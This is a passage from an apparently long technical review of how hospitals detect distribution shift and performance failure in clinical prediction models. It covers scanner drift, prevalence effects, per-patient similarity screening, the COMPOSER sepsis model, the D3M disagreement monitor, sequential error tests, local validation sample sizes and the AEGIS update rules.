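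With 1,000 new images, the method correctly identified 95% of prevalence shifts and 85% of mixed shifts. With 500, it identified 89% of the shifts caused by differences in scanners or in how staff took the images. The researchers created these shifts by resampling public datasets, so real ones may be less clear-cut. The method also has no category for outcome-relation shift, so it would not detect a change such as radiologists adopting a stricter definition of pneumonia.

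Knowing the kind of shift matters because similar changes in predictions can need opposite corrections. Suppose that 10% of patients have a disease, and that a new scanner makes every image look more suspicious, which multiplies the predicted odds by 2.25. A patient with a true risk of 20% now receives a prediction of 36%. The right correction is to divide the odds by 2.25. But a hospital that saw the predictions rise might conclude that the disease's prevalence had risen to 20%. The standard correction for that change multiplies the odds by another 2.25, which would raise the patient's prediction to 56%. The hospital could not recognize this mistake from the size of the shift, but it could if it knew that the scanner was responsible.

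### New scanners and software updates

A scanner can disrupt a model without changing its AUC. If the scanner raises every score by the same amount, the ranking of patients stays the same, but more of them cross a fixed threshold. This changes the model's *operating point*, its balance between sensitivity and specificity.

In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) tested a model that detects breast cancer on mammograms. They set the threshold so that sensitivity and specificity were equal on one manufacturer's scanner, then ran the model on images from three others. The AUC held up on all three, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity changed substantially. The lead author worked for Kheiron, which develops such models.

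On one scanner, *Youden's index* (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was only 0.295. A model with this value might catch 99% of cancers but clear only about 30% of healthy images, or the reverse. Correcting the scores raised the index to 0.651, which corresponds to about 83% sensitivity and 83% specificity if the two are equal. On the other two scanners, the correction restored the balance between sensitivity and specificity but left the index almost unchanged, so it mainly exchanged one type of error for the other.

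The correction replaces each new image's score with the score at the same percentile on the original scanner. For example, an image that scores higher than 90% of images from the new scanner gets the score that was higher than 90% of images from the original scanner. This requires images from about 250 patients but not their diagnoses. However, it assumes that the patients on both scanners have a similar distribution of risk. If cancer were twice as common at the new hospital, the correction would lower the scores and hide the difference.

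A software update can have the same effect as a new scanner. When the researchers simulated an update that sharpened the images, the model's operating point shifted immediately. The scanner and the kinds of patient would have stayed the same, so comparing ages, diagnoses and risk factors would not have shown that the model needed a new threshold. Comparing the images or the model's outputs could have detected the change.

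### When the disease is rarer

A change in prevalence can make a model much less useful without changing its sensitivity, specificity or AUC. Its precision, or *positive predictive value*, falls as the disease becomes rarer. Suppose a hospital tests 1,000 patients with a model that has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If 10% have the disease, the model correctly flags 90 of the 100 sick patients and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 healthy ones, so its precision is 50%. If only 1% have the disease, it correctly flags 9 of the 10 sick patients and wrongly flags 99 of the 990 healthy ones, so its precision is about 8%.

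A competition to detect early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus is a real example. In this condition, acid reflux has changed the lining of the lower oesophagus, and doctors inspect it regularly with a camera because a small number of patients develop cancer. Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, gave competitors 3,095 training images, 158 of which showed cancer or its early stages. They tested 11 teams' models on another 26,408 images, about 12% of which were positive. They then repeatedly resampled the test images to include one positive image for every 100 normal ones, the ratio they expected in routine practice.

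The winning entry, a combination of 40 models, had an AUC of 0.92. With its threshold set to catch 90% of positive images, its positive predictive value was 32% on the full test set (about 2 false alarms for each correct one) and 3.5% at the realistic rate (about 28). No team reached 4% at the realistic rate. Both tests used the same models and the same normal images, and all the images came from the same type of endoscope, so comparing equipment or typical patients would not have revealed the problem.

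The winning team had adjusted its predictions for the expected rate of 1 in 100. Such an adjustment doesn't change how the images are ranked, so it cannot improve the predictive value at a fixed sensitivity. Improving it requires flagging fewer normal images as cancer. At a rate of 1 in 100, a model that catches 90% of positive images can flag at most 0.9% of normal ones for half of its alarms to be correct. The winning model's figures imply that it flagged about 27% of normal images.

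## Screening each patient for similarity to the training data

A detector that compares batches of images can reveal a new scanner or a change in a hospital's patients, but not whether a doctor should trust the device on a particular scan. In *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, Coleman (2026) proposes Digital Similarity Analysis, a tool that would check each patient's image for similarity to the training data before an AI device reads it. The paper is a policy proposal, and the tool does not yet exist. Coleman runs the health care AI programme at the Paragon Health Institute, a US policy institute.

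### Coleman's objections to the alternatives

Coleman starts from gaps in the evidence for devices already on the US market. Only about half of 903 AI devices approved by the Food and Drug Administration had a clinical performance study when they were approved. In a separate survey of 950 devices, manufacturers had recalled 60, and devices without validation had more recalls per device.

One remedy is for an independent body to test each device on new patients and certify it. Coleman objects that the body would need scans from many kinds of patient and machine, and experts to label them. The cost could make certified devices too expensive for rural hospitals. Manufacturers also update their software, and a certificate would describe the device only as it was on a single date. Nor would it show whether the device suits an individual patient.

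An easier remedy is to review only the training data. Coleman objects that a dataset can include every age and ethnic group and still contain images that look much alike. A patient whose scan looks different may then be at risk even if the data represent their demographic group well. Scans also vary with the machine and the technician.

Physicians could instead read the manufacturer's description of the training data and decide whether it covers each patient. Coleman doubts they would always do this, since many neglect drug labels. Manufacturers also regard training data as valuable property and may write the descriptions with competitors in mind.

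These objections are reasonable, but certification, unlike the other options, measures how often the device is right, because it is a form of external validation. Coleman's comparison counts the need for many real patients' scans as a drawback of certification, yet checking the device against the correct readings of those scans is how a failure would be found.

### How the score would work

Under the proposal, a hospital would send the patient's image to software run by the manufacturer or an outside vendor. The software would compare it with the images used to train and test the device, without showing those images to the hospital. If the patient's image were an outlier, the physician could skip the device, ask for a second check of its result, or use the result with less confidence.

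The score would combine four quantities:

- the image's similarity to the training images as a whole
- the share of training images that closely resemble it
- its similarity to the test images as a whole
- its similarity to the single most similar test image

Coleman would give the test images more weight because the manufacturer used them to check the device's performance. A training image's influence is harder for outsiders to judge because it depends on settings only the manufacturer knows. Coleman lists existing algorithms that could make the comparisons, including one that compares brightness and contrast and others that match shapes regardless of size and rotation. He gives no formula for combining their results.

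The software would not copy the device's own method of extracting features from an image, since that would expose trade secrets and require custom work for every device. As a result, the score cannot show which differences affect the device, so it may give false alarms like those Badea and colleagues produced with chest X-ray models.

The score also doesn't reflect whether the device read the similar test images correctly. With the imaginary model 2, for example, an older patient would pass because they resemble many test patients, even though the model has a high error rate in that group. The device's error rate on the test images most like the new one would be more useful to the physician, and the manufacturer could provide it.

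Coleman acknowledges that an outlier result means only that similar images were poorly represented in training or testing, and does not predict a failure. Researchers would still need experiments to determine how dissimilar an image must be to justify a warning. Coleman suggests a pilot in the Veterans Health Administration, which has 1,380 facilities.

### Evidence from mammograms

In *Distance Metrics Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance of AI Oncology Models for Clinical Deployment*, an abstract from a 2025 radiation oncology conference, Ahmed, Lu and Kalpathy-Cramer report very strong correlations between distance and performance. They used 108,230 mammograms from 21,729 patients, taken on four types of scanner, and trained neural networks to classify breast density. They correlated each network's performance across scanners with six measures that can be calculated without labels for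 the new images.

The best measure of the images' features was *transport distance*, the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into another. Its average correlation with performance was −0.977, so performance fell as distance grew. The best measure based on the networks' predictions was *average thresholded confidence*, with an average correlation of 0.962 and a median of 0.900. To use it, an analyst takes the network's known accuracy on familiar images, say 80%, and finds the confidence level that 80% of those images exceed. If 65% of new images exceed that level, the predicted accuracy on the new images is 65%.

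The number of images is large, but each correlation compares whole datasets, and the abstract does not give the number of datasets. If a correlation of −0.977 came from four scanners, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.26 to almost −1. Each of the two headline figures is also the best of three candidates. Breast density is visible in the image itself, so its relation to the image is probably more stable than, for example, the relation between a patient's records and sepsis.

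Even if the correlations hold up, they support a different tool from Coleman's, one that a hospital could use to estimate a network's average performance on a new scanner once researchers had measured the correlation on several others. Ahmed and colleagues did not test whether the network was more often wrong about individual mammograms that looked unusual.

### A sepsis model that declines to predict

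The University of California San Diego already uses a model that screens each patient for similarity to its training data. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes this model, COMPOSER, a neural network that estimates every hour how likely a patient is to develop sepsis. If the patient's data are too unlike the training data, COMPOSER gives the result "indeterminate" instead of a risk.

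COMPOSER first compresses the patient's data into a short list of numbers. It compares this list with two reference sets from the development data, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. For each set, it calculates

p = (number of reference examples at least as atypical as the new one) / (number of reference examples).

An example is atypical if the angles between its list of numbers and the other examples' lists are large. For each set, p is the share of examples that are at least as atypical as the new patient. If 30 of 1,000 sepsis examples are, p is 0.03 for that set. COMPOSER makes no prediction only if p is 0.05 or less for both sets, so a patient who fits either set gets a prediction.

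The reference sets include only development cases that fell within limits on missing data and on the model's own error. The researchers chose the limits that gave the best results, with extra weight on catching sepsis. COMPOSER therefore compares new patients with cases it handled well, which Coleman's score would not do.

The researchers developed COMPOSER in San Diego and tested it there and at Emory University Hospital in Atlanta, with 515,720 patients in total. At Emory, they compared it with a simpler neural network that used the same number of features.

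| Emory patients | Model | AUC | False alarms per 100 patient-hours | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | COMPOSER | 0.925 | 4.3 | 90.7% |
| Intensive care | Simpler network | 0.910 | 29.6 | 67.0% |
| Emergency department | COMPOSER | 0.938 | 3.8 | 94.7% |
| Emergency department | Simpler network | 0.910 | 17.2 | 82.1% |

Shashikumar and colleagues credit the rejection rule for the reduction in false alarms, but the comparison cannot show that the rule caused it. Unlike the simpler network, COMPOSER also gives less weight to old measurements, and the main results do not include a run of COMPOSER with the rule switched off.

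In intensive care, COMPOSER rejected 25% to 28% of the hours in which patients did not have sepsis. Its false alarm rate across all such hours was 23.7 percentage points lower than the simpler network's. For the rejection rule alone to produce that difference, at least 85% of the rejected hours would otherwise have had to contain false alarms. The other changes to the model therefore probably contributed.

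The size of the reduction is also uncertain. The paper reports that the simpler network had 23% precision in Emory's intensive care units. Sepsis accounted for 3% of hours there, so a model with 67% specificity could reach a precision of at most about 9%, even if it caught every case. The researchers presumably calculated precision and specificity in different ways.

The rule rejected 25% to 28% of intensive care hours, and the share was nearly as high at San Diego, its home hospital, as at Emory. Most rejections therefore did not come from moving to an unfamiliar hospital. Missing measurements are a likely cause.

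COMPOSER's rejection rule was fairly safe for patients with sepsis. It rejected 12% to 14% of their hours in intensive care and 7% to 10% in the emergency department. Typically, about 1% of these patients had every relevant hour rejected, so they would never have received a prediction when it mattered.

Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied two San Diego emergency departments that began sending COMPOSER's alerts to nurses in December 2022. They compared 5,065 patients with sepsis before the change with 1,152 in the five months after it. Mortality after the change was 9.5%, compared with the 11.4% that a statistical model predicted without the alerts, an estimated reduction of 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5).

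The actual rate beforehand was 10.3%, so more than half of that estimate comes from the prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. The researchers did not randomize patients and had no comparison group from the same months. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. The researchers did find a plausible mechanism, as patients received antibiotics sooner when nurses responded that they would notify a doctor immediately.

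The study compared the whole alert system with no alerts, so it does not show whether the rejection rule saved lives. Besides using the rule, the hospital had physicians review COMPOSER's predictions before launch, and Boussina and colleagues then measured its sensitivity and precision every two weeks. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a successor that keeps the rule. When the risk score is uncertain, the successor also uses a language model to consider 19 possible diagnoses, including conditions that resemble sepsis.

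### Finding unfamiliar patients in hospital records

Any such screen must first detect patients who are unlike those in the training data. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested 58 combinations of detector and prediction model on two intensive care databases, eICU and MIMIC-IV. The table gives the highest AUC any combination achieved in distinguishing these patients from the rest.

| Unfamiliar patients | Familiar patients from eICU | Familiar patients from MIMIC-IV |
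|---|---|---|
| From the other database | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Not white (familiar patients were white) | 0.61 | – |
| From other units (familiar patients were in a cardiac unit) | – | 0.80 |
| Aged 70 or under (familiar patients were older) | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| One value multiplied by 10 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| One value multiplied by 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

A score with an AUC of 0.61 is of little use for screening. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar patients follow bell curves of the same width, a threshold that flags 10% of familiar patients would flag only about 19% of unfamiliar ones. At an AUC of 0.80, it would flag about 46%.

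The poor results for age and ethnicity are partly understandable, since a 65-year-old's records may look much like a 75-year-old's. Such similarity does not explain the failures on altered values. A heart rate of 800 is impossible, yet the best detectors often rated records with errors of that size as less unusual than normal ones. The best method also varied from test to test. One detector separated eICU patients from MIMIC-IV patients perfectly but did worse than chance at recognizing patients from outside the cardiac unit.

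A model's own confidence could not replace a separate detector. A simple neural network trained on MIMIC-IV was usually more confident about patients from eICU than about patients from MIMIC-IV, and a detector based on its confidence had an AUC of only 0.13. A transformer, a more complex type of network, had the same problem to a lesser degree.

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) tested 40 methods of detecting out-of-distribution images and found that most did significantly worse when a foreign object or mark looked unlike the part of the image that mattered for the diagnosis. Coleman's tool would need to detect such objects and marks.

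These benchmarks measure whether detectors recognize unfamiliar patients, not whether the clinical model fails on them. But in the doctoral thesis *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI*, Azizmalayeri (2026) reports that predictions were worse for out-of-distribution patients in two applications, comparing intensive care units and predicting falls. These findings and the heart-valve results support Coleman's idea better than the mammogram correlations do, because they concern individual patients. They apply mainly to patients unusual enough for a detector to find.

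### Who bears the cost of a refusal

Patients with rare characteristics would lose access to the device most often. Suppose a hospital has 900 patients with typical scans and 100 with unusual anatomy, and the check flags 5% of the first group and 40% of the second. It would refuse the device to 45 patients with typical scans and 40 with unusual anatomy, so the second group would make up 10% of all patients but 47% of those refused.

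Refusing to use the device on patients unlike those in the training data protects them only if the device would have made their care worse. Suppose doctors working alone miss 20% of cancers, and doctors with the device miss 10% in typical patients and 15% in unusual ones. The device is less accurate for unusual patients, but refusing to use it would raise their rate of missed cancers from 15% to 20%. If the device instead led doctors to miss 30% of cancers in unusual patients, refusing to use it would help them. A similarity score cannot distinguish the two situations.

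Coleman recognizes part of this problem. Coleman's proposal builds on an argument by the ethicists Robert Vandersluis and Julian Savulescu for using AI only in groups where it performs well. In one of their examples, doctors would withhold a breast cancer algorithm from men because it was trained only on women. Coleman replies that a rule based on demographics could deny people a device that would have worked for them, and prefers to judge each image. Judging each image would help a man whose scan resembles those in the training data, but not a man whose scan looks different, even if the device would have read it correctly.

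The other two responses to a warning shift the burden to clinicians and patients. A second check takes a specialist's time and may delay treatment. Telling a physician to trust the result less leaves the physician to guess how much less. Shashikumar and colleagues say the same difficulty arises with COMPOSER, because it is not obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate result differently from a low-risk one. They suggest ordering more laboratory tests when data are missing, but more tests cannot make a patient with rare anatomy more similar to the training data.

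Rural hospitals could also bear much of the burden, although Coleman hopes they will be able to afford the tool. If a hospital's older scanner produces images unlike those in the training data, the check might flag nearly every patient there. The manufacturer would lose little by comparison, and the accuracy it reports for the tool might even improve if it left out the refused patients.

### The EU's rule on training data

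Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires manufacturers to train, validate and test a high-risk system on data that are sufficiently representative for its intended purpose. As far as that purpose requires, the data must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the manufacturer intends the system to be used. A manufacturer that wants to sell a device to rural hospitals may therefore need scans from those hospitals' machines, which would reduce the number of patients who differ from the training data.

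The rule does not yet apply to medical devices. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*) that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The later date is for AI in products with their own EU safety laws, a group that included medical devices in the original Act. That date is uncertain for medical devices because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to stop applying these duties to them directly.

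## Testing for failure instead of difference

A hospital needs an alarm when its model starts to fail, not every time its patient population changes. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes a monitor called D3M that aims to distinguish failures from mere population changes without outcome data. It compares the deployed model's predictions with those of alternative models that fit the development data about equally well.

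### Disagreement between equally good models

Suppose a model predicts a disease from age, and the development patients were all between 40 and 60. Many curves would fit those patients well and give similar predictions for a 50-year-old. At 85, one curve may have levelled off while another is still rising, and the development data cannot show which is right. The deployed model's accuracy is therefore in doubt at a hospital with many 85-year-olds. An increase in 45-year-olds would also shift the age mix, but the curves would still give similar predictions for those patients.

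When two models make yes-or-no predictions and disagree about a patient, exactly one of them is right. If they disagree about 30% of patients, their error rates must add up to at least 30%, so at least one model is wrong for 15% of patients or more. That model could be the alternative rather than the one being tested, so disagreement indicates possible failure without measuring it.

To apply this idea, the developer trains a neural network whose last layer produces a range of plausible outputs for each patient. The deployed model's prediction is the average of that range, and random draws from the range take the place of the alternative models.

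The developer then sets the alarm threshold using development patients held back from training. The software draws a batch of, say, 50 of them and generates 5,000 alternative sets of predictions. For each set, it calculates

Disagreement rate = (patients whose prediction differs from the deployed model's) / (patients in the batch),

and it records the highest of the 5,000 rates. Repeating this for 1,000 batches gives 1,000 maximum rates, which show how much disagreement to expect when nothing has changed.

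At the hospital, the software calculates the maximum rate for 50 new patients in the same way. If the permitted false alarm rate is 10%, it raises an alarm when the new rate reaches the 90th percentile of the recorded rates. The hospital doesn't need outcomes or the development patients' records.

### Results on clinical data

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on two medical datasets where models were known to do worse at new hospitals. One model detected heart disease. It was trained on data from patients in Cleveland and Hungary, and the new patients were in Switzerland and at a veterans' hospital in Long Beach. The other model detected cancer in images of lymph node tissue. The table shows how often each method raised an alarm when the permitted false alarm rate was 10%.

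| Method | Heart disease, 10 patients | 20 patients | 50 patients | Tissue, 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 38% | 25% | 69% | 89% | 93% | 99% |
| Detectron (an earlier disagreement method) | 24% | 57% | 82% | 97% | 100% | 96% |
| Membership model | 15% | 51% | 98% | 11% | 59% | 59% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 9% | 12% | 27% | 42% | 62% | 69% |
| Comparison of model outputs | 13% | 22% | 46% | 16% | 38% | 87% |

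On the tissue images, both disagreement methods detected the failure from far fewer cases than the ordinary shift detectors. With 50 patients from the heart disease data, the membership model did best. D3M's results at that sample size had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between training runs, so one hospital's copy of the monitor might work well and another's hardly at all. With 200 patients, D3M detected the failure 99% of the time.

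These figures may overstate D3M's performance. The researchers chose its settings partly for a high detection rate, which a hospital could not do if it had never seen its model fail. They also repeated the training until they had ten runs with a false alarm rate below 10% on familiar patients, and excluded the other runs. A hospital could do the same, because that step requires only development data.

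A high detection rate is of limited value if the monitor also reacts to harmless shifts, and neither dataset tests that. To test it, Nguyen and colleagues used GEMINI, a collection of general medicine ward records from more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals. They trained a model to predict death within 14 days on data up to 2017 and monitored it in batches of 200 patients until the end of 2021. The patients, laboratory values and treatments changed over that time, especially during the COVID-19 pandemic, but the model's performance barely fell. D3M, with a permitted false alarm rate of 5%, rarely raised an alarm, while the ordinary detectors did so more often. The detector of chest X-ray shifts in Ontario, by contrast, raised an alarm when COVID-19 arrived even though the model's average AUC held steady.

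A monitor could also fail to raise an alarm because it is insensitive, so the researchers ran a second test on the same records. They trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and gradually added patients over 85 to the test batches. Performance fell, and D3M raised an alarm, but so did every other method. The test therefore shows that D3M can detect a failure in these records, but it doesn't show that D3M does so better than a comparison of ages would. Mortality was 0.8% in the younger group and 7.8% in the older one. If performance means the share of correct predictions, even a model that predicted survival for everyone would score 7 percentage points lower on the older group than on the younger one.

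### What disagreement cannot reveal

The theory behind D3M assumes that the outcome depends on the features in the same way in both populations. D3M would therefore miss the failure at imaginary hospital B, where only the laboratory test had changed. The deployed model and its alternatives receive the same features as before, so they disagree as often as before. Every other method that works without outcomes has the same limitation, unless it assumes something about how the relation between the features and the outcome changes.

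Even when the relation is stable, the mathematics supports D3M in only one direction. If the model's error rises, some model that fits the development data well must disagree with it more often on the new patients, because the true relation is itself such a model. Nguyen and colleagues also try to prove the reverse, that more disagreement implies more error. Their proof requires the disagreement rate to rise by at least twice the total variation distance between the populations. But a new mix of patients can raise a disagreement rate by at most that distance, so no real shift can satisfy the condition.

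The theorem guarantees a limit on false alarms only for shifts that do not increase disagreement among well-fitting models. Some shifts increase that disagreement without changing accuracy. The evidence that D3M ignores harmless shifts therefore comes from the hospital records rather than the theorem.

D3M can also miss a harmful shift if the alternatives disagree with the deployed model at least as much on development patients as on new ones. Nguyen and colleagues show that a poorly trained model makes this more likely. Their guarantees also assume that the features determine the outcome exactly, which is rarely true in medicine, where two patients with identical records can have different outcomes.

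### Tracking error as outcomes arrive

If a hospital learns its patients' outcomes, it can monitor the model's error directly. But it will want to check often, and repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, run each month on that month's new patients, has a 46% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year when nothing has changed.

Podkopaev and Ramdas avoid this with confidence limits that hold at every moment simultaneously. The developer calculates an upper limit on the model's error in the development population. The hospital calculates a lower limit on the error in its own patients and updates it with each new outcome. The alarm rule is

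lower limit at the hospital > upper limit in development + tolerance,

where the tolerance is the loss the hospital is willing to accept, such as 5 percentage points. The hospital can check after every patient, for as long as it likes, and the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level fixed in advance.

The method makes no assumption about the kind of shift, so it can detect the failure at hospital B. It does assume that the measure of error has a maximum value and that patients are independent. It can be used when outcomes arrive late or some are missing. But if the hospital learns outcomes only for patients whose doctors ordered a test, the method tracks the model's error in those patients and may miss a failure in the others.

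The average error rate over all patients since launch also rises slowly after a late failure. If a model errs on 10% of its first 10,000 patients and 25% of later ones, the running average does not reach 15% until after another 5,000 patients. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore describe a version that starts a new test at each time point, so that earlier good results cannot offset a recent decline.

The software in *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses outcomes to rank each new prediction error by size among those in a reference group. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The software places imaginary bets that the ranks will be unusually high or low, and its imaginary wealth keeps growing only if the ranks have become predictable. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 100 times its starting value is at most 1%. A hospital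 could use that 100-fold growth as its alarm threshold.

WATCH also runs a second monitor that uses only the features. When that monitor detects a new mix of patients, the software gives more weight to reference patients who resemble the new ones. The main monitor then raises an alarm only if the errors are larger or smaller than the new mix would explain. Prinster and colleagues diagnose an outcome-relation shift if only the main monitor raises an alarm, and a covariate shift too extreme to correct by weighting if both do.

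In experiments with medical spending data, WATCH detected a harmful change after an average of 116 observations, compared with 537 for the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas. When both methods controlled the average time between false alarms instead of the chance of ever raising one, WATCH took 102 observations and the other method took 111. An unweighted version of the betting method was as fast as WATCH, so the weighting reduces unnecessary alarms but does not speed up detection.

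These delays assume that each outcome is known right after the prediction. For death within 30 days, a hospital would have to add a month. WATCH also requires the new patients to overlap with the reference group. Its diagnosis of the cause can mislead when the patient mix and the relation between patient characteristics and outcomes change together, since both monitors would then raise an alarm. An alarm does not always mean harm, because the software tests for changes in both directions and an unexpected improvement can trigger it.

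### Separating new patients from faulty records

A drop in the recorded number of earlier hospital visits could mean that a hospital's patients have become healthier, or that a link between two databases has broken. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, show why the cause matters when analysts estimate a model's performance without new outcomes. Their main example is a music streaming service whose model predicts which customers will leave. They measured how far the estimates from two existing methods were from the model's true F1 score, a number from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall.

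| What changed | Assuming no change | Reweighting old customers to match new ones | Treating the shift as a recording fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers used the service less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A failed database link set activity to zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate for one cause and worse than doing nothing for the other. After the link failed, reweighting treated active customers whose activity was recorded as zero as if they had stopped listening, so it overstated their chance of leaving.

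Leest and colleagues handle the two causes separately. They start with older data with known outcomes. If the system's logs show that a link failed for 40% of recent records, they break the same link in 40% of the old records. They then reweight the old records to match the new population, using only features that the fault did not touch, and run the model on them. Comparing its predictions with the known outcomes gives an estimate of current performance. Repeating the test without the fault shows how much repairing the link would improve performance.

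The experiments used twelve public datasets and three prediction tasks that unfold over time, with deliberately introduced faults. Treating the two causes separately generally improved the estimates of both performance and the gains from repairs. The approach would suit hospitals, where changes in how staff extract data can look like changes in patients, as happened with the emergency visit counts in the readmission model described earlier. But the method cannot reproduce unlogged faults. It also assumes that patients who match on the unaffected features have the same distribution of other features and outcomes as before, so it would miss a new diagnostic definition.

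### The price of local validation

Local validation can detect all of these failures because it compares predictions with the outcomes of the hospital's own patients. *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (Youssef et al., 2023) argues that a model's success at other hospitals does not establish that it is reliable at a new one, and proposes that each hospital test a model before using it and at regular intervals afterwards. The long decline in EuroSCORE's calibration shows why one test is not enough.

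Later guidance, including that of the Joint Commission and CHAI, also favors testing for failure but leaves many details unspecified. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance of August 2025 lets manufacturers get planned updates approved in advance if they state how they will test them. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, object that neither US nor EU rules specify which measures or thresholds should trigger a response. They also cite a review of 943 adverse events involving AI devices, which found that the US reporting system has no way to record a gradual decline in performance, because such a decline is not an adverse event.

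The cost of a local test depends mainly on how many patients have the outcome. To estimate a sensitivity of 85% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs

n = 1.96² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.05² ≈ 196

patients with the outcome. If 7% of patients have it, as with sepsis at Michigan, the hospital must follow 196 / 0.07 = 2,800 patients. At 1%, it must follow 19,600. The emergency department in Green, Ohio, where 1% of visits involved sepsis, would need about 20 months to see that many.

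A less precise question is cheaper to answer.

| Aim of the test | Patients with the outcome | All patients, at 7% | All patients, at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a sensitivity of 85% to within 5 points | 196 | 2,800 | 19,600 |
| Estimate it to within 10 points | 49 | 700 | 4,900 |
| Detect a fall to 75%, four times out of five | 114 | 1,600 | 11,400 |
| Detect a fall to 33%, almost always | 20 | 290 | 2,000 |

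The last row uses the 33% sensitivity that Michigan measured for the original Epic model. Suppose a hospital expects a sensitivity of 85% and raises an alarm if the model catches 12 or fewer of 20 patients with sepsis. A model that performs as expected would trigger the alarm about 0.6% of the time, and one with 33% sensitivity would trigger it more than 99% of the time. A hospital could detect a failure of that size from fewer than 300 admissions.

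### Objections to repeated testing

The most common objection to testing for failure is the delay in waiting for outcomes. This matters less to a hospital deciding whether to adopt a model, because it can run the model on past patients whose outcomes it already knows. The objection is harder to answer for a model in use, where a new treatment may have changed the outcome relation last month. The hospital can track an earlier outcome, such as survival at six months instead of five years, or use D3M or a feature comparison as a provisional warning. But the model may still predict the earlier outcome well when it fails on the later one, and the provisional warning will miss a change that affects only the outcome relation.

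The numbers in the table apply to small hospitals. These hospitals can combine their results with those of similar hospitals, but a pooled result can hide the differences that local validation should reveal, such as the different thresholds hospitals needed for Epic's second sepsis model.

They can also begin with the overall outcome rate. Measuring a rate of 7% to within 2 points takes about 625 patients, compared with 2,800 for the sensitivity estimate. This would detect predictions that are generally too high or too low, which caused much of the calibration error in the Tufts team's tests. It would not show whether the model had stopped ranking patients correctly.

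The third objection is harder to answer, because a useful alert changes the outcomes a hospital would use to judge it. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that models can alter clinical decisions as doctors come to trust or distrust them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without treatment, and a model flags 85 of them along with 100 other patients. Its sensitivity is 85% and its precision is 46%. If doctors treat everyone it flags and prevent 40 of the 85 deteriorations, 60 patients will still deteriorate, 45 of whom were flagged. The measured sensitivity falls to 75% and the precision to 24%, although the model is as good as before.

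The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Duke's definition of sepsis requires an order for a blood culture, so an alert that prompts a doctor to order one can help create the outcome it predicted.

A hospital can avoid both problems before launch by running the model without alerts until it has enough outcomes. After launch, it could switch off alerts for a random 10% of patients and measure sensitivity only in them. At a 7% outcome rate, it would then need 28,000 patients instead of 2,800, and some of those without alerts might be harmed. If that risk is unacceptable, the hospital can compare patient outcomes with and without the alert system, as the study of COMPOSER in San Diego did. However, this tests the whole system, not the accuracy of the model's predictions.

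### Fixed rules for updates and alarms

Repeated tests are of little use unless someone has decided which results justify withdrawing or replacing a model. AEGIS, a framework from the Karolinska Institute in Sweden, sets these criteria in advance. According to the Greek news site Newsbeast, it appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* on October 13, 2026, and is meant to support decisions by manufacturers and regulators, not replace them.

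AEGIS keeps one test set unchanged and never trains on it. It first tests the current model on new data, then adds the data to the next version's training set after experts have reviewed them. Each new version then receives one of four decisions. Afdideh and colleagues demonstrated the rules on eleven successive versions of a sepsis model, using records of 20,336 patients from one hospital. The fixed test set contained 4,067 of these patients.

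| Decision | When it applies | Versions in the sepsis test |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | Performance or any safety measure is below its minimum | 1 |
| Clinical review | Performance is just above the minimum, or has fallen too far below a fixed reference | 1 |
| Conditional approval | The new data have shifted slightly, or the model raises concerns such as unfairness | 1 |
| Approve | Every check passes | 8 |

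The rejected version caught 43% of sepsis cases, below the minimum of 65%. The fixed reference guards against gradual decline. If the rules compared each version only with the previous one and allowed a loss of 1 point, ten updates could lower performance by 10 points without a warning. The 2020 paper on approving updates identifies a similar weakness in methods that continually choose among versions. These methods keep the error close to that of the best available sequence of versions, but even that sequence may perform poorly.

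AEGIS separately raises an alarm about the model already in use if that model's performance on recent patients is below a minimum or much worse than on the fixed test set, or if the data have shifted substantially. The last condition is a similarity check and can trigger an alarm about a model that still works. In the sepsis test, a major shift triggered an alarm at the ninth version, which itself passed every check. At the eleventh, AEGIS rejected the new version and raised an alarm about the old one, so no available model was safe under its rules.

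Afdideh and colleagues describe their thresholds as illustrative, and any hospital that adopts such rules has to allow for chance variation in test results. A model with a true sensitivity of 68% would fall below a 65% minimum in about 18% of tests on 196 patients with sepsis. AEGIS allows confidence intervals instead of single values, but an interval narrow enough to distinguish 68% from 65% would require more than 900 patients with sepsis.
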